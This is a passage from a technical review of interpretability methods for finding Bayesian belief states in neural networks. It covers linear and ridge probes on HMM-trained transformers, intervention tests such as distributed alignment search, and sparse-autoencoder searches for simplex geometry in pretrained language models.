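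| Only the MLP is accurate, and it beats the same MLP on both baselines | The encoding is non-linear in some other way, or the right target is missing from the list |
| Only the MLP is accurate, but it does equally well on a baseline | The probe may be computing the belief |
| The errors depend on the latest tokens more than on b | The layer holds a partly computed belief or copied tokens |
| No probe is accurate | The belief is at another site, spread across layers or absent, or the probes are too weak |

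If the probes for b and log b do equally well, the process probably doesn't produce beliefs extreme enough to distinguish b from log b. An accurate probe for log(bE) at the last layer is less informative than it looks, because such a probe must exist for any network that predicts well.

The baselines matter even when every probe is linear. A linear probe for log b, followed by a softmax, is the same as the logistic probe that recovered the exact belief from three copied tokens. Without a token baseline, a network that only copies its input would therefore appear to store log-probabilities.

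## Testing whether the network uses the decoded belief

A probe can pass all of these controls and still decode something that the network doesn't use. Suppose we added a neuron to a Mess3 transformer, and the neuron's activation equaled the belief in state 1 but it had no outgoing connections. A linear probe would recover that belief perfectly, but deleting the neuron wouldn't change the network's predictions. Trained networks can also contain unused copies. For example, a belief that attention used in the middle of the network can remain in the residual stream at the end, where it no longer affects the output.

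To test whether a network uses a belief, researchers change the belief inside the network and check whether the output changes to match. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) did this with language models that recommend options to a user. It injected the average activation from 500 examples in which the belief about one feature was especially strong. The recommendations changed to match the injected belief, while injecting a random vector barely changed them. However, the intervention had to be large.

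### Exact targets for an intervention

With an HMM, we can calculate exactly what the output should be after the change. In the running example, the probability that the next token is a 1 is 0.26 + 0.48 × (belief in A). If we move the represented belief from 0.8 to 0.2, that probability should fall from 0.644 to 0.356. If it stays at 0.644, the network doesn't use what we changed.

Emneby and colleagues call a probe intervention-faithful to the extent that moving the decoded belief changes the network's output as the process's own formulas predict. Their intervention loss measures the shortfall as the mean squared distance between the network's new output and the correct one. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* points out that the correct output depends on which belief the researcher moves. The probability that the next token is a 1 should be 0.8 if the belief is set to certainty that A will emit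 that token, but 0.74 if it is set to certainty that A emitted the last one.

### Distributed alignment search

A researcher can also search directly for directions that change the output correctly, without starting from a probe. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces part of the base's activation with the corresponding part of the source's, and runs the rest of the network. If the copied part holds some variable of an algorithm, the output should match what the algorithm gives for the base input when only that variable takes its source value.

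It is hard to know which part to copy. In a toy example from the paper, a two-neuron network answers "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20°, so each neuron mixes the two. For the inputs (0, 1), the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94. The network adds these values and subtracts 1.8, which gives −1.2, and a negative result means "false". Copying the first input from (1, 1) should change the answer to "true", but copying the first neuron's value, 0.60, gives −0.26, which is still "false". Undoing the rotation, copying the first coordinate and rotating again gives 0.08, which is "true".

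For larger networks, DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal). Swapping learned directions gave the right output up to 100% of the time, compared with at most 73% for swapping groups of neurons.

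They also got a perfect score for a language model that judges whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". But the directions that seemed to hold this relation split almost perfectly into a part for each word, so the model had stored the two words and not the relation. The equality directions did not split this way. The same check would be useful for beliefs, because if the directions for a belief split into parts that each carry one recent token, the network has probably copied the tokens instead of computing the belief.

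### Three ways to choose the directions

Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of finding the belief in the original Mess3 transformer, using activations after the final layer normalisation. The first was an ordinary least-squares probe. The second was a ridge probe, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. They tried about a dozen values of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. The third was DAS, which they trained directly on interventions.

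Steering with a probe meant making the smallest change to the activation that would shift the probe's reading by the desired amount. The tests started from three beliefs, one near each corner of the triangle, and steered toward 496 targets spread evenly over it.

They ran a similar comparison on Llama-2-7B, a pretrained language model, with 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The target was the person's birth year, and the activation came from layer 8 at the end of the name. Here they replaced the activation's component along one direction with the same component from another person's prompt, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's.

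| | Probe error | Intervention loss | Variance along the directions | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, ordinary | 9.46×10⁻⁵ | 0.214 | 1.16×10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge | 3.99×10⁻³ | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 3.21×10⁻³ | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

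In both networks, the ordinary probe read the target most accurately, but intervening with it had almost no effect on the output. Its loss of 13.7 on Llama is the same as the loss from leaving the activation unchanged. Its loss of 0.214 on Mess3 is probably also close to the loss without intervention, which would be about 0.22 if the starting beliefs were close to (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). On Mess3, the ridge probe's reading error was 42 times that of the ordinary probe, but its intervention loss was 110 times smaller. On Llama, ridge and DAS only halved the loss, so neither gave full control.

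DAS's low intervention loss is expected because DAS was trained to minimise it. Ridge regression's loss was nearly as low, which is more informative because each ridge probe was fitted only to read the target, and the interventions were used only to choose among the probes. The chosen ridge direction has little overlap with Llama's largest principal component, which has a variance of 25,570, so ridge did not simply pick the directions with the most variance.

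### Why ordinary regression favours quiet directions

The principal components of the activations are uncorrelated, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each one. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one component and fⱼ the target, both with their means subtracted. The weight w on that component minimises

Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σzⱼ² + λ) = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives

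w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the component and the target. In ordinary regression λ is zero, so a tiny covariance can produce a huge weight if the variance is tinier still.

In a finite sample, a component unrelated to the target still has some covariance with it by chance, typically about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The ordinary weight is then about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows as σᵥ shrinks. In the Llama experiment, σ_f is 1 and n is 8,000, so an unrelated component with a standard deviation of 1 would get a weight of about 0.011, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 would get about 1.1.

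The chosen penalty for Llama was 10,000, which adds 1.25 to every variance. This cuts the quiet component's weight from 1.1 to about 0.0001, while a component with a variance of 100 keeps 99% of its weight. Most of Llama's components do look unrelated to birth year. Emneby and colleagues found that 3,976 of the 4,096 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero.

Too large a penalty can make steering worse. As λ grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, but they also shrink toward zero. The steering rule must then change the activation more to shift the reading by the same amount, and the output overshoots. This may be why the intervention loss on Mess3 rose again at high penalties even though the angle to DAS did not.

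### Why held-out accuracy missed the problem

On Llama, held-out data did reveal a problem with the ordinary probe. When Emneby and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the prompts, its error was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest. The ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples, the standard formula for overfitting predicts that the ordinary probe's error would rise from 0.05 to about 0.39, so chance correlations can explain the whole gap.

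On Mess3, the ordinary probe's held-out error was 4.3×10⁻⁴, about a tenth of ridge's 4.9×10⁻³, yet it still had no effect on the output. Testing on held-out data can show that a correlation arose by chance, but not whether the network uses a real one. The main Mess3 fit covered every sequence of up to eight tokens, so it had no sampling noise. The quiet directions contain real traces of the belief, although nobody has established where those traces come from.

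### How much of the failure is numerical

On Mess3, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, or a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁹, held 0.915 of the ordinary probe's squared weight. Such networks usually run in single precision, in which neighbouring numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so this variation is probably just rounding error. Layer normalisation would produce such a direction. It subtracts the mean from each activation vector, so before any learned rescaling the coordinates add up to zero, and the direction in which they all increase equally has no variance except from rounding. Fitting the probe divides the covariance by the variance in that direction, which is close to dividing zero by zero, so the resulting weight depends on the software.

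If this inference is right, most of the ordinary probe's weight is meaningless. Even so, rounding error would not fully explain the failure. The probe's directions have an overall variance of 1.16×10⁻⁸, which would have to come from the components with the remaining 8.5% of the weight. Those components would therefore have an average variance of about 1.4×10⁻⁷, or a standard deviation of nearly 0.0004, which is thousands of times the rounding error. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS on only the seven heaviest components, which held over 99.9% of the weight, and found no direction that changed the output. A search of the 100 heaviest components in Llama, which held 35% of the weight, found none either.

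These components seem to have no effect on the output partly because the interventions on them were small. The larger a probe's weights, the less the activation has to change to shift the probe's reading. Judging by the variances in the table, the ordinary probe moved the Mess3 activations about 20,000 times less than the ridge probe did for the same change in belief. Swaps along a low-variance direction are just as small. The experiments therefore show that the natural variation in these directions doesn't affect the output, but larger changes might.

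Two further tests would help distinguish these explanations. A researcher could discard every component whose variance is within rounding error and refit the ordinary probe. Or they could fit a regression that predicts activations from beliefs, then steer by adding the change in activation it predicts. This second test uses the covariances instead of the probe's weights, so low-variance directions would hardly matter, and it has no penalty to tune.

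### The distorted triangle

The ridge and DAS planes steered the Mess3 network well, but the belief triangle looked distorted in both. We would expect this if the final layer uses log-probability coordinates. The logits set the log-ratios of the next-token probabilities, so a plane that controls the output should show log(bE) rather than b. The best affine map from log(bE) to b leaves an error of about 0.0035, summed over the three coordinates, which is close to the 0.0032 published for the DAS plane. If 0.0032 is an average over the coordinates instead of a sum, the comparable prediction is only about 0.0012, and log-probabilities explain only part of the distortion.

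The remaining intervention loss fits this explanation too. Steering moves the activation, and so the log-probabilities, along a straight line, but the correct log-probabilities follow a curve. For an optimal network with this layout, starting from a belief of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), straight-line steering alone would leave a loss of roughly 0.0015. The measured losses were about 0.0019. Both comparisons are inferences from the published figures, and three measurements on the same network could test them:

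1. Fit log(bE), as well as b, to the positions of the activations in the plane. The error for log(bE) should be much smaller.
2. Compute from the weights which two directions the output layer reads, and measure their angle to the plane.
3. Steer toward the log-probabilities that the new belief implies, instead of toward the belief itself. The loss should fall well below 0.0019.

Even a perfect result from an intervention after the final normalisation can't show whether the network uses the belief to compute later beliefs, because only the output layer follows. Testing that would require changing the activations at an earlier layer and checking the predictions several tokens later, for which the HMM also gives exact targets. This test works better for a recurrent network than for a transformer, in which later positions can attend to the original tokens and bypass the change.

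### Interventions through a non-linear map

If a network stores a belief along a curve, adding a fixed vector can't change the belief correctly everywhere. Suppose the network stores only log-odds. Raising a belief from 0.5 to 0.65 takes a shift of 0.62, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 takes a shift of 1.56. A non-linear intervention uses an invertible map φ to split the activation into the belief b and a remainder r that holds everything else. It then replaces b with the new belief b′ and maps back:

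a′ = φ⁻¹(b′, r)

Geiger and colleagues noted that DAS could use any invertible, differentiable map, but they kept to rotations because others are harder to implement efficiently. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks. Each layer of such a network divides its input into halves x₁ and x₂ and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are small neural networks. Subtracting G(y₁) from y₂ gives back x₂, and subtracting F(x₂) from y₁ gives back x₁, however complicated F and G are. Sutter and colleagues applied these maps to equality judgements and sentences, not belief states, but the method would be the same. Manifold steering, which moves activations along a fitted curve, is a more restricted way of doing this.

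### Why unrestricted maps match almost anything

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues, that a flexible enough map can align any network with any algorithm that gives the same outputs, rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed.
- Every input produces a different activation at every layer.
- Some activation at every layer can produce any given output.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
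- The network solves the task.

The map is powerful mainly because of the second assumption, that every input has its own activation. This lets the map identify the inputs and act as a lookup table. For each pair of base and source, it can send the swapped coordinates to an activation that produces the required output. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely meet this assumption, if we ignore rounding.

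Belief states make the problem worse because the belief determines the whole prediction. After a swap, the output should match the source's output. A map could therefore pass the test by putting the entire source activation in the coordinates labelled "belief", regardless of what the network had computed.

Changing only part of a belief would be a harder test. Suppose a network is trained on two copies of the two-state process, with base beliefs in A of 0.919 and 0.416 and source beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. The pair 1, 1 should have a probability of 0.322 under the base beliefs. Replacing only the first belief with the source's should lower this to 0.164, whereas a map that copied both source beliefs would give 0.229. A flexible enough map could still pass by using a lookup table, but it would need an entry for each combination of base and source.

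In experiments, flexible maps hid differences that linear maps showed. In the equality network, linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at the first, but maps built from reversible networks were nearly perfect at all three. These flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained equality networks. They also aligned two small language models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, with an algorithm for a sentence task that the models never learned. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn that task at around step 3,000 of training. The linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own, but the most complex map's accuracy barely changed.

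The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the map, though. One algorithm for the equality task stores only the first object and does the rest of the computation in the last step. Even reversible networks used as maps scored only about 50% on this algorithm, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

### Restricting the map

One reply is to allow only simple maps. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps because success with a non-linear one is weaker evidence. Restricting the map to a rotation, as DAS does, also gives some protection against finding structure that isn't there. When Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks, it did no better than chance unless the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

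Linear maps alone would miss a belief stored non-linearly, but the HMM lets us choose specific non-linear candidates in advance, such as log b or a product of separate beliefs. For example, a linear map followed by a softmax has no more parameters than a linear probe. It can decode a belief stored as log-probabilities, but it has little capacity to memorize a lookup table.

Linear maps can pass intervention tests for the wrong reasons too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one direction distinguishes the inputs and another, unrelated direction controls the output. Suppose the value along the first direction is −1 for sentences about a man and +1 for sentences about a woman, and the second direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. DAS can choose a line halfway between the two directions. Copying the coordinate along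 that line from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence raises the values along both directions by 1. The verb becomes plural, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

They found such a map in Pythia-1B, an English language model, using a rotation followed by a small linear map on two coordinates. They also tested a more plausible variable, whether a two-digit addition carries a one. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotations alone had failed to find a carry variable, but the slightly richer maps found directions that controlled it. Deleting those directions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that normal addition doesn't use them, but not proof, because other parts of the model might have compensated.

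Another check is where the natural activations lie. For real subject-verb agreement, the activations of plural sentences already lay in the region where the model outputs plural verbs. For the spurious features, both groups lay in a region where the output didn't change, and swaps pushed them out of that region. The same could happen with a belief if DAS combined an unused copy of it with directions the output layer uses. The 29° angle between the ridge and DAS planes on Mess3 doesn't rule this out, but comparing the DAS plane with the output layer's directions could.

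### Unseen inputs and natural activations

Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another set, its accuracy was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts that in a minimal sense every network may implement every algorithm that solves its task, but argues that an implementation explains little unless it helps predict behaviour in new cases. New cases are easy to produce with an HMM. A researcher could train φ on short histories whose belief states lie in one part of the triangle and test it on longer histories whose belief states lie in another part.

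The same paper holds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. This suggests a further test, on histories where the trained network predicts badly. If the network uses the decoded belief, that belief should be wrong in a way that matches the bad prediction. A probe that does its own inference from copied tokens would give the correct belief and fail to predict the mistake.

A final safeguard is to keep the changed activations close to ones that occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions, including DAS, often produce activations outside the natural range. For example, if the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In a small network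 that Grant, Han and colleagues built by hand, adding the average difference between two classes changed the answer as intended, but in one of the two cases it did so only by activating a unit that is inactive for every natural input.

Grant and colleagues reduce this divergence with a penalty on the distance between the changed activation and the average of natural activations that have the intended values. Adding a small amount of this penalty to DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic test, directions trained only on a version of the penalty gave a divergence of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for directions trained only on the network's outputs. Accuracy was equally high, and the penalty-trained directions transferred better to new classes. They stress that lower divergence doesn't rule out an active hidden pathway. Divergence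 in directions that later layers ignore doesn't undermine a claim about the output.

For an HMM, a researcher can easily find the required averages by looking up histories that lead to nearly the intended belief. But some divergence is hard to avoid when the layer also stores copies of recent tokens. After three Bs, no natural activation encodes a strong belief in state 1 of Mess3, so an intervention that inserts this belief contradicts the tokens stored in the same layer. If the output doesn't match the new belief, the network may be relying on those tokens, or it may be in a state that never occurred in training.

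## Belief states in pretrained language models

Most of the networks discussed so far learned one known process during training, so researchers could calculate the correct belief state. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, and nobody can list the hidden states of the process that produces it. Researchers can still calculate an exact posterior if they put a sequence from a known HMM in the prompt, much as Sarfati and colleagues did with normally distributed numbers. For ordinary text, they have to search the activations for geometry like that of a belief state, without knowing what the belief is about.

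### HMM sequences in the prompt

Dai, Gao and colleagues found in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) that pretrained models can predict sequences from hidden Markov models with nearly optimal accuracy. This task is harder than Mess3 was for a network trained on it, because the pretrained model must infer the matrices from the prompt while tracking the hidden state. Early in the prompt, even an ideal observer who had to infer the matrices would hold a different belief from one who knew them, so the posterior computed from the true matrices becomes the right target only as the prompt grows.

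In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, the same group tested 12 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 75 HMMs with four hidden states each. The HMMs varied in the randomness of their transitions, the noise in their emissions and the number of distinct tokens (two, four or eight). Prompts were up to 4,096 tokens long. The models' predictions generally approached those of an exact Bayesian observer as the prompt grew. The Qwen models did this most consistently, while the OLMo models got worse on prompts of about a thousand tokens or more. One HMM produced only a single repeated token, which most models failed to keep predicting.

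The researchers also compared the models with four kinds of algorithm that learn from the prompt alone.

| Algorithm | How it predicts the next token |
|---|---|
| Baum–Welch | repeatedly re-estimates the HMM's matrices, then updates a belief with them |
| Spectral | counts single tokens, pairs and triples, and builds update matrices from the counts |
| Linear n-gram | adds up a separate contribution from each of the last n tokens |
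| Non-linear n-gram | uses what followed the same string of n tokens earlier in the prompt |

The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it predicted well even from very short prompts, whereas the language models improved gradually. Each of the other three resembled the models in some settings but not all.

They also trained a one-layer transformer on a single three-state HMM. It attended mostly to the last six tokens, and its activations after attention encoded a sum of separate contributions from those tokens. But its outputs matched a lookup table over whole strings, which such a sum can't reproduce exactly, so the feed-forward stage must apply a non-linear step, as it does in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

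### The Principal Activations Probe

Several algorithms can make similar predictions, so the researchers also looked inside one model, Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 2,048 activation dimensions. Their method, the Principal Activations Probe, has four steps:

1. Record the activation at one layer and position for 4,096 sequences from an HMM, and compute a target for each, such as the exact belief.
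2. Apply PCA to the activations from 80% of the sequences and keep the top k components.
3. Fit a ridge regression from those k coordinates to the target, and score it on the other 20%.
4. Take two sequences whose most likely states differ. Run the model on one, change its activation using the other, and check whether the top prediction becomes the one that the other sequence's belief implies.

The researchers changed the activation in three ways. They replaced all of it, replaced only its top k components, or made the smallest change within those components that moved the probe's reading to the new belief. Keeping only the top components prevents the problem Emneby and colleagues found, in which a probe puts huge weights on directions that hardly vary.

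For a three-state HMM with three tokens, nine components gave a high R² in layers 0 to 3 and 20 to 26. With 243 components, the fit was nearly perfect from layer 1 onward. The recovered beliefs formed a fractal like those found in small transformers, but it looked noisy even where R² was high.

The shuffled-label check described earlier adds little to the held-out score, and a baseline fitted to recent tokens would be more informative. One symmetrical HMM with about the same randomness as the researchers' HMM keeps its state with probability 0.83 and emits its own token with probability 0.70. Over all its three-token histories, weighted by frequency, the best affine function of the raw tokens reaches an R² of about 0.98, and on long histories it would still reach roughly 0.96. A model that only copied the last few tokens forward would therefore also give a high R² and a noisy fractal.

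### Decodable beliefs that the model bypasses

The interventions are more informative than the fits. The researchers compared two settings with four states and four tokens, keeping eight components. In one, the state changed often and the tokens were clear, so the latest token was nearly enough for a good prediction. In the other, the state changed slowly and the tokens were noisy, so a good prediction required combining evidence from many tokens.

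All three kinds of change steered the model in both settings. But in the slow, noisy setting they failed at layers 0 to 2, even when the researchers replaced the whole activation, and even though a probe could already decode the belief there. Later layers evidently did not rely on that copy of the belief. They can attend to earlier positions, which the researchers had left untouched, and recompute the belief from them.

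A further experiment supports this explanation. Replacing only the activation just before the current position had little effect, but replacing the preceding four to six activations was often enough to transfer the other sequence's belief. The effect was strongest in later layers and with noisy tokens.

The difference between what a probe can read and what determines the model's predictions was even clearer in OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly. A probe could read the exact belief with a high R², but replacing the whole activation with one from another sequence did not produce the prediction implied by that sequence's belief. At the last layer, this replacement gives the model's own prediction for the other sequence, so the failure there means that the model's predictions did not follow the belief in its activations.

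The researchers also tried targets taken from the candidate algorithms. A forecast based only on the latest token was easy to decode in both settings, but changing it had almost no effect in the slow, noisy setting. The linear n-gram's forecast was the most effective target overall. The researchers conclude that language models use something like a short weighted window of recent tokens, even where a longer memory would predict better. This is plausible, but the test scored each change against the prediction of the algorithm that supplied the target, which favours any algorithm whose forecasts resemble the model's own. Near the output, it is easy to move a forecast toward the model's usual answer, however the model arrived at that answer.

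### What the top components can hide

The number of principal components kept, k, affects which layers seem to represent a belief. When the researchers varied k from 4 to all 2,048 dimensions, small values gave the worst fits in the middle layers, and most of the improvement came by 64 to 128 components. HMMs with noisier tokens needed more components. Someone who kept only eight might conclude that the belief disappears in the middle layers and returns later, when it has only spread over more directions.

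The interventions at eight components have the same limitation. If they fail in a middle layer, the model may still use the belief through directions the probe discarded.

A rise in R² with k can have two causes. The belief may lie in lower-variance directions, or the extra components may hold curved functions of the belief that a regression can combine into a nearly linear one. Adding the third component of a helix, for example, lets a linear regression recover position along the curve. Fitting a small non-linear probe to the top eight components could help distinguish the two causes. If it matched the linear fit at 128 components and beat its own recent-token baseline, the belief would already be present in those eight components in curved form. The researchers used only linear probes and acknowledge that this limits their conclusions about non-linear representations.

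### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* describes a compromise between HMM sequences and real text. Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary documents while a hidden variable nudged it along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the variable kept its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight values. The experimenter could compute the model's token probabilities under each nudge, so Bayes' rule gave an exact posterior over the variable at every token.

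A transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained on this text alone. The best linear probe for the posterior had an R² of 0.49 and picked the true state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the exact posterior. But a linear probe on a second transformer, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other state at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first model's score therefore came from recognising the eight nudges, and only about 0.08 from learning the ring. The experiment used no non-linear probe, so some of the information the linear probe missed could be encoded non-linearly.

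The ring shows that PCA can exaggerate a structure or miss it. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the top two components, but part of that came from leftover traces of the previous state, which was always a neighbour. When only the tokens before the first change of state were used, the ring disappeared from those components. A direct search for a plane in which the averages followed a circle in the right order found one that explained 38% of their variance. The true order explained more variance than any of the 2,519 other possible orders, so the effect is probably real, but it is modest because the average over all orders is exactly two sevenths, or about 29%.

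### Searching for a simplex without labels

When no posterior is available, Levinson's 2026 method looks for the shape of a belief instead. It starts with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation x from a large dictionary of directions, called features:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

The coefficients z can't be negative, and training penalises using many at once, so only a few are above zero for any token. Levinson used an existing SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, in which about 68 features are active per token.

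The next step groups features whose directions lie close to a common low-dimensional subspace. For each group, a second autoencoder, AANet, compresses the activations into K weights that add up to one and reconstructs the activations from those weights. The weights locate each activation in a simplex with K corners. Because AANet is non-linear, the simplex can be curved in activation space.

Levinson first tested the method on a small transformer trained on a five-part process like the one Shai and colleagues used. Each part matched a different cluster. Linear regression from the clusters to the true beliefs gave R² values from 0.31 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.61. For the Mess3 clusters, the method also correctly chose three corners. However, these results come from the best of many settings, and identifying that setting required the true beliefs, which are not available for Gemma.

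In Gemma, the search produced 13 candidate clusters with at least three corners. Levinson's main test compares how well the simplex weights and the best single feature in the cluster predict the model's behaviour for each of 50 tokens. If the weights carry information about a mixture, they should predict it better. Levinson ran the test separately on activations near the corners and in the interior, and included three null clusters for comparison. The table gives the share of tokens for which the weights were the better predictor.

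| Cluster | Features | Near corners | Interior | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | passed | |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | |
| null 512_138 | 51 | 0% | failed | 0.358 |
| null 512_345 | 47 | 2% | failed | 0.150 |
| null 768_310 | 17 | 16% | failed | 0.272 |

Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one version. Levinson's results table supports the claim that no null cluster passed near the corners. In the discussion, Levinson writes that four clusters passed only in the interior but names just two, and only two fits the total of five.

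The contrast with the null clusters is weaker than it looks. If five of the 16 clusters passed for reasons unrelated to being candidates, all three nulls would still fail 29% of the time. Two of the nulls have about twice as many features as the largest candidate, so their best single feature has more chances to win the comparison. The published p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁵, are calculated as if the 50 tokens were independent evidence, although all 50 comparisons use the same activations and weights.

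Levinson also steered the model toward individual corners and scored how well the changes in its text matched what was expected. Of the eight candidates that qualified for this test, cluster 768_596 scored highest, but the best null cluster scored higher than the other seven, so steering supports at most one candidate.

That candidate's corners roughly correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text, although Levinson suspects that the second-person corner is a default rather than a distinct state. A single feature accounts for at least 97% of the cluster's activity at each corner, so the weights near the corners are almost a three-way label, which can outperform any one feature without describing a mixture. In the interior, where a graded belief should matter most, the weights had a mean R² of −0.003, compared with 0.093 for the best feature. Cluster 512_181 is better evidence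 for a mixture because its weights outperformed the best feature both near the corners and in the interior, but its corners have no clear meaning and it did not qualify for steering.

### How tiling imitates a simplex

An SAE can produce a simplex shape whatever its features respond to. Since its coefficients can't be negative, everything it builds from three features lies in a cone, and a slice through that cone is a triangle with one feature at each corner. Ray and colleagues expect text from many sources to produce cones too, with each cone growing as evidence for its source accumulates. A cone among SAE features is therefore weak evidence for a belief.

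The features may instead tile a continuous quantity, so that each responds to one part of its range. Suppose a model stores the time of day on a circle, and three features cover just over eight hours each, so that neighbours overlap slightly. Halfway between the centres of two features, both are active, and a simplex fit might give weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0). The model is certain of the time, but these weights look like uncertainty between two states. At most two features are active at once, so the activations stay on the edges of the triangle, whereas beliefs over three states can also fill its interior.

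SAEs do tile simple curves. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that adding features slightly lowered the loss, because each feature then covered a smaller arc. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile them. The cones that Ray and colleagues predict vary in a similar way, so tiling might be less common for beliefs about sources than for circles.

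Language models seem to show a mixture of cases. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish tiling from capture, in which a small fixed group of features spans, and is active across, the whole curved shape. They found that in practice sparse autoencoders (SAEs) combine the two and spread a shape over many redundant features, so individual features reveal little about the shape.

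They also found that similarity between feature directions is not always enough to identify which features belong to one shape. They instead look at which features tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other. Levinson's clusters depend on directions alone, so the search could have split a real belief between clusters or missed it. Patterns of joint activity could also help identify tiling, because features that tile a shape tend to exclude one another.

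### Why a curved simplex needs labels

If a belief simplex is flat and its corners represent certainty, the positions of the corners determine the weights at every point. The point halfway between two corners, for example, has to be an even mixture of them. This doesn't hold for a curved simplex, because AANet's non-linear decoder can compensate for a change in the weights. Suppose the activations lie along a curved edge between two corners. AANet could describe a point on it by a weight s or by s², and a suitable decoder would reconstruct the activation equally well from either. A point with weight 0.5 in the first description has weight 0.25 in the second, so we can't tell from a good reconstruction which weight is the probability, if either is.

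Beliefs stored as log-probabilities cause a related problem. Certainty would be infinitely far away, so the simplex would have no true corners, and the fit would have to use the most extreme activations in the sample as corners instead. With two states and beliefs between 0.02 and 0.98, a belief of 0.8 would get a weight of 0.68 if the fit spaced the log-odds evenly, and 0.81 if it spaced the probabilities evenly.

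The model's predictions can partly solve this problem. The probability of any continuation is linear in the belief, so a researcher could look for weights that make the model's output probabilities as close to linear in those weights as possible. In an HMM, this would determine the spacing along an edge. But in real text, other features of the context also change the predictions, and over a short range the output probabilities could also be close to linear in a continuous quantity such as the time of day.

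The text with a planted variable would give a more reliable check because its exact posteriors are known, and it is much closer to ordinary writing than an HMM sequence is. A researcher could train an SAE on the transformer that learned from that text, run Levinson's search without the labels, and compare the weights with the exact posterior. This would show how often the search finds a real belief and how often it returns tiling instead.
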